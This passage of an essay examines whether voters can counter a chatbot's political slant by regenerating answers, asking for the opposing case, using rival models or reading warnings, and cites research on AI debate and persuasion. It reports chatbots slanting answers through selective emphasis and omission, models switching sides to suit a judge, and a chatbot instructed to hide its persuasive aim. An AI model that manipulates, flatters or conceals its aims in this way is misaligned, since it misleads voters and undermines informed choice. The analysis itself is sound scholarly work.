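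Aggregate audits are much less use to the woman herself. Suppose an audit found that 3 per cent of answers about deferring property tax wrongly said that no interest was due. She still would not know whether her answer was one of them. A newspaper reader can compare a criticism with the column she read, and a rival can find the exact advertisement in an ad archive. An aggregate audit deliberately removes the link between its findings and particular conversations to protect users. She could ask someone who knows the subject to check her own chat, but she would have to suspect a problem first.

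An audit may also come too late for voters to use. The Princeton team published its results on 9 November, six days after the election. That was fast for research, and the results may help before the next vote. The Observatory's regular tests and the Dutch warning came in time but, as a trade-off, left out people's real histories with their chatbots.

If the company keeps logs, it could find the people who got the wrong answer about interest and tell each of them, without any outsider having to read their conversations. A newspaper can't do this, because a printed correction reaches only whoever opens the paper that day.

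The company therefore partly decides how much of these conversations auditors can see. A neighbour who talks about the tax over the fence has no record to hand over. But a company that records every chat, forbids outsiders to test its chatbot and publishes only the statistics it likes cannot blame the lack of scrutiny on conversations being private.

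## Whether a second answer, a second chatbot or another source supplies a rival voice

An audit cannot show whether the particular answer given to the woman worried about her mother was slanted, so she may have to check it herself. Suppose a chatbot persuades her on Sunday evening to vote for the bus tax on Tuesday's ballot. She has more easy ways to hear the other side than most newspaper readers had. She can press a button for a new answer, ask the same chatbot for the case against the tax, ask a competitor's model, or read the local news.

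The traditional liberal remedy for bad arguments is to answer them instead of banning them, which lawyers call counter-speech. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" for discussion to expose it. The woman has two days, which is long enough if one of her four options actually supplies an opposing voice.

### What Mill wanted from an opponent

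In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even of that. If she can't answer the reasons on the other side, she has no ground for preferring her own. Mill thought she had to hear those reasons from people who believe them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". He didn't think it was enough to hear them from her own teachers, along with the teachers' refutations.

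A chatbot's summary of the case against the tax seems to fail this test, because it doesn't come from anyone who opposes the tax. The same system that produced the argument for the tax also selects which objections she hears. Similarly, a court looking for independent advice would probably not have accepted Miss Skinner's own summary of the reasons for Miss Allcard to keep her money.

But Mill wanted sincere opponents largely for practical reasons. People who hold a view usually know its best arguments and try hardest to make them. Where an important truth has no real opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. By that standard, a chatbot's case against the tax might be good enough if it were as strong as a committed opponent's.

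There is some reason to doubt that a chatbot asked to argue against its own answer would supply a strong rival voice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own "beliefs", meaning the side they pick when researchers let them choose. A chatbot that leans towards a bus tax may therefore make a weaker case against it. The models also became much more likely to switch sides when the researchers described a judge who held the opposite view, whereas Mill wanted opponents who would hold their position whoever was listening.

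### Pressing the button again

A regenerated answer comes from the same model, with the same training, instructions and, if memory is on, information about the woman. Suppose 95 per cent of the model's answers support the tax, and each answer is independent of the others. If she generates three answers, the chance that at least one doesn't support the tax is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). She would need 14 answers to have a roughly even chance of seeing one.

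She may also mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Three neighbours who reach the same view separately give her some evidence about the tax, but three answers from one model are more like one neighbour repeating himself. If the model would favour the tax 95 per cent of the time whether or not it was a good idea, its consistency is not evidence that the tax is a good idea.

That calculation assumes that each answer takes a side, which makes a dissenting answer easy to recognise. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never openly endorsed a candidate, and its slant seemed to lie in what it emphasised. A chatbot could mention in every answer that pensioners may defer the tax, never mention the interest, and always decline to say how she should vote. She could regenerate the answer many times without seeing any reason for suspicion.

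Regenerating an answer is more useful for catching invented details. If one answer gives 65 as the age from which owners can defer payment and the next gives 70, she knows to look it up.

### Asking for the other side

Experiments on AI debate give more support to asking the same chatbot for the opposing case. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. AI safety researchers developed the method to help people judge systems that know more than they do.

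Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either a single GPT-4o adviser, which defended a side chosen at random, or two that argued against each other.

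Two opposing advisers raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with a single adviser it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The single adviser moved some people towards the right answer and others away from it. When it defended the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49 per cent still gave the right answer. The advantage of two opposing advisers over one was clear among people with mainstream views, but among the sceptics it could have been due to chance.

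Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with less familiar scientific and technological subjects. People chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single adviser. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent accuracy, and people who read the debates were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

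In both studies, the same model argued both sides. People still judged better even though neither debater had a conviction to defend, which counts against Mill's demand for sincere opponents. But it fits his remark that a clash of opinions does most good to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". The debates probably helped because each side had an advocate whose job was to answer the other.

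An ordinary list of arguments for and against the tax isn't a debate, because the arguments aren't responses to one another. The woman could get closer to a debate by telling the chatbot to make the strongest case it can against the tax and then attack its first answer. She might then also hear about the interest on deferred tax, which she couldn't have asked about by name.

Arguing with an opponent may also make people more willing to reconsider their views. Earlier studies of social media found that just seeing opposing political views can polarise people further. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), some participants instead talked with a chatbot that disagreed with them before they discussed the issue with another person, and the researchers think this may help people rethink their position. People who rethink a position don't necessarily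 improve it, however. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own side against an AI partner softened their views more than people who wrote an essay alone, but their views on three other issues they hadn't discussed did not change.

The debate experiments used questions with right answers, whereas nobody can score the woman's vote on the bus tax as correct or incorrect. A debate might help her weigh the tax against her mother's pension, but these results don't show that it would.

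### Opening a competitor's model

A second company's chatbot protects well against some kinds of slant. If the bus company has paid one developer, or an employee has quietly edited one system prompt, as happened with Grok, the competitor's model should be unaffected. A second chatbot protects much less against a leaning both models acquired from similar training text or similar ideas about what a good answer looks like.

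There is evidence that chatbots share political leanings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies that found a left-wing slant in what language models write about US politics. One of them, David Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), gave political questionnaires to 24 conversational models from a range of developers, and most scored left of centre. Those models are now old, and a questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model would explain a local tax. The Dutch regulator's test was closer to a voter's situation. Across the four chatbots, one of the same two parties came first more than half the time, so a Dutch voter who opened a second chatbot could easily have mistaken a shared tendency for confirmation.

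If four in five models lean towards the tax, a second model picked at random will usually lean the same way as the first. Consulting it is still worthwhile, because it may mention a fact the first left out even if both reach the same conclusion. But the woman should give their agreement less weight than agreement between two people who had worked separately.

A second source supplies a rival voice only if the user bothers to consult it. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Putting sources on the screen therefore doesn't mean that people will read them. These figures don't show how carefully people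 check political answers, though, because they can include searches where there is no reason to click further, such as looking up a shop's opening hours.

### When the opposing case comes second

Even a good rival source may come too late to counter the first. Political scientists have studied this with competing frames, which are different ways of describing what an issue is about. In one experiment, people who read an editorial about free speech were more willing to let a hate group hold a rally than people who read one about public safety.

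*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) summarises several experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman. When people met both sides' strongest frames at the same time, the frames tended to cancel out. If one frame was stronger, it had more influence even when people heard the weaker one repeatedly. When days or weeks separated the two frames, most people followed whichever came last. For example, people who first read that limiting urban sprawl would preserve open space, and later that it would raise housing costs, tended to oppose the limits. But people who had formed a strong opinion at the start mostly kept it.

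But participants in those experiments couldn't look anything up between the two messages. Druckman and colleagues changed this in a study of 547 people's views on health care reform, run in late 2010 and early 2011. When people could choose their own reading after the first message, the result reversed. The first message dominated, and people rejected the later one. The effect was about as large as if the first message had been repeated several times. Druckman and colleagues' explanation is that people looked for material that agreed with the opinion they had just formed.

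This makes the woman's plan to check the chatbot's answer afterwards less likely to work. By Sunday evening she already supports the tax, and when she searches the news she may click on the headline about crowded buses and skip the one about pensioners. Regenerating the answer could make this worse, since the new answer repeats the same case. She would do better to ask for both cases together, before she forms a view.

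A rival's strength matters as well as its timing. Her neighbour may well oppose the tax, but in British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was far more persuasive than ordinary members of the public. If he has to answer a chatbot's long, fluent case from memory, he may offer little effective opposition. An equally capable AI opponent would be a fairer match.

There is little direct evidence on rival AI persuaders in politics. Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for opposing candidates, but each participant heard from only one of them. The debate experiments showed each person both sides but tested factual questions. It is reasonable to expect two equally capable chatbots to cancel out much of each other's influence on a vote about buses, as strong competing frames do, but this is an inference from older experiments with short written messages.

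### Can a warning replace an opponent?

A voter who hears no opponent may supply some of the opposition herself if something prompts her to. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

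In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against people's initial views, or for a randomly chosen side if those views were near the middle. Without a warning, opinions moved by about 8.4 points on average. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent, with a plausible range from 37 to 60. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no clear further difference. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's general trust in AI.

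Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a warning needs to contain to reduce a chatbot's influence. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. With no notice, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference (13.1 points). When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to take and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

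The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, but this experiment suggests such a notice does little to reduce persuasion. Quoting the instructions works better, but only if the campaign is truthful about them.

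These results are more encouraging than those for sponsorship labels on books or Carrella's warnings about microtargeting. They also differ from the conspiracy dialogues, where Costello and colleagues found no clear effect from telling people that the AI would try to persuade them. That warning could plausibly have weakened persuasion by as much as six points or strengthened it by more than two, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

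Suspicion can also keep people from accepting true claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to win participants over to the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party's outlook. In the strongest version of this warning, Republicans also read about donations to Democrats by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to President Trump's inaugural fund.

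The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, with a plausible range from 16 to 40. A milder message, which said only that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, had no detectable effect. With no message, 34.4 per cent of people completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1 per cent with the strongest message, so if the economists were right, the warning left more people with a false belief.

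The strongest message about Altman contained only true statements, yet it made the same company look hostile to both parties. Any politician who dislikes a chatbot's answers could use the same method, whether or not the chatbot is biased.

The warnings did make people behave a little more like opponents. They wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT after the strongest bias message, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. But the woman can't learn from a warning that the city charges interest on deferred tax. A warning can make her doubt true and false claims equally, whereas a real opponent would give her something specific to check.

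### What newspaper readers actually did

A defender of chatbots can reply that this standard is too high, because most newspaper readers didn't seek out opposing views either. Druckman and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people's preference for information they agree with was stronger in politics than on any other topic. It would be unfair to compare someone who reads two newspapers with someone who believes the first thing a chatbot tells her.

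The fair comparison is between what each person hears without making a special effort. The homeowners' letter reached the newspaper's reader while she was turning the pages. She might have skipped it, or rejected it because the column had already convinced her, and another editor might not have printed it at all. The newspaper's advantage is therefore smaller than the ideal case suggests, but it remains, because somebody else chose to print the reply and she could come across it without first suspecting the column.

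Chatbot users hear from other sources too. Participants in the basic-income experiment that Velez and colleagues ran could still read the news and talk to friends, but the researchers didn't vary this, so nobody can say how much those sources account for the tiny effect of covert persuasion.

On a local ballot measure, a voter's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a campaign leaflet and a sign in someone's garden. A chatbot that sets out both cases well would leave her better informed, and it could do the same for people who would never buy a second newspaper. This makes the default answer more important than the options offered alongside it. If the first reply includes the strongest objection, she hears it before she has made up her mind, whereas if she has to ask for it, she may stop looking before she does.
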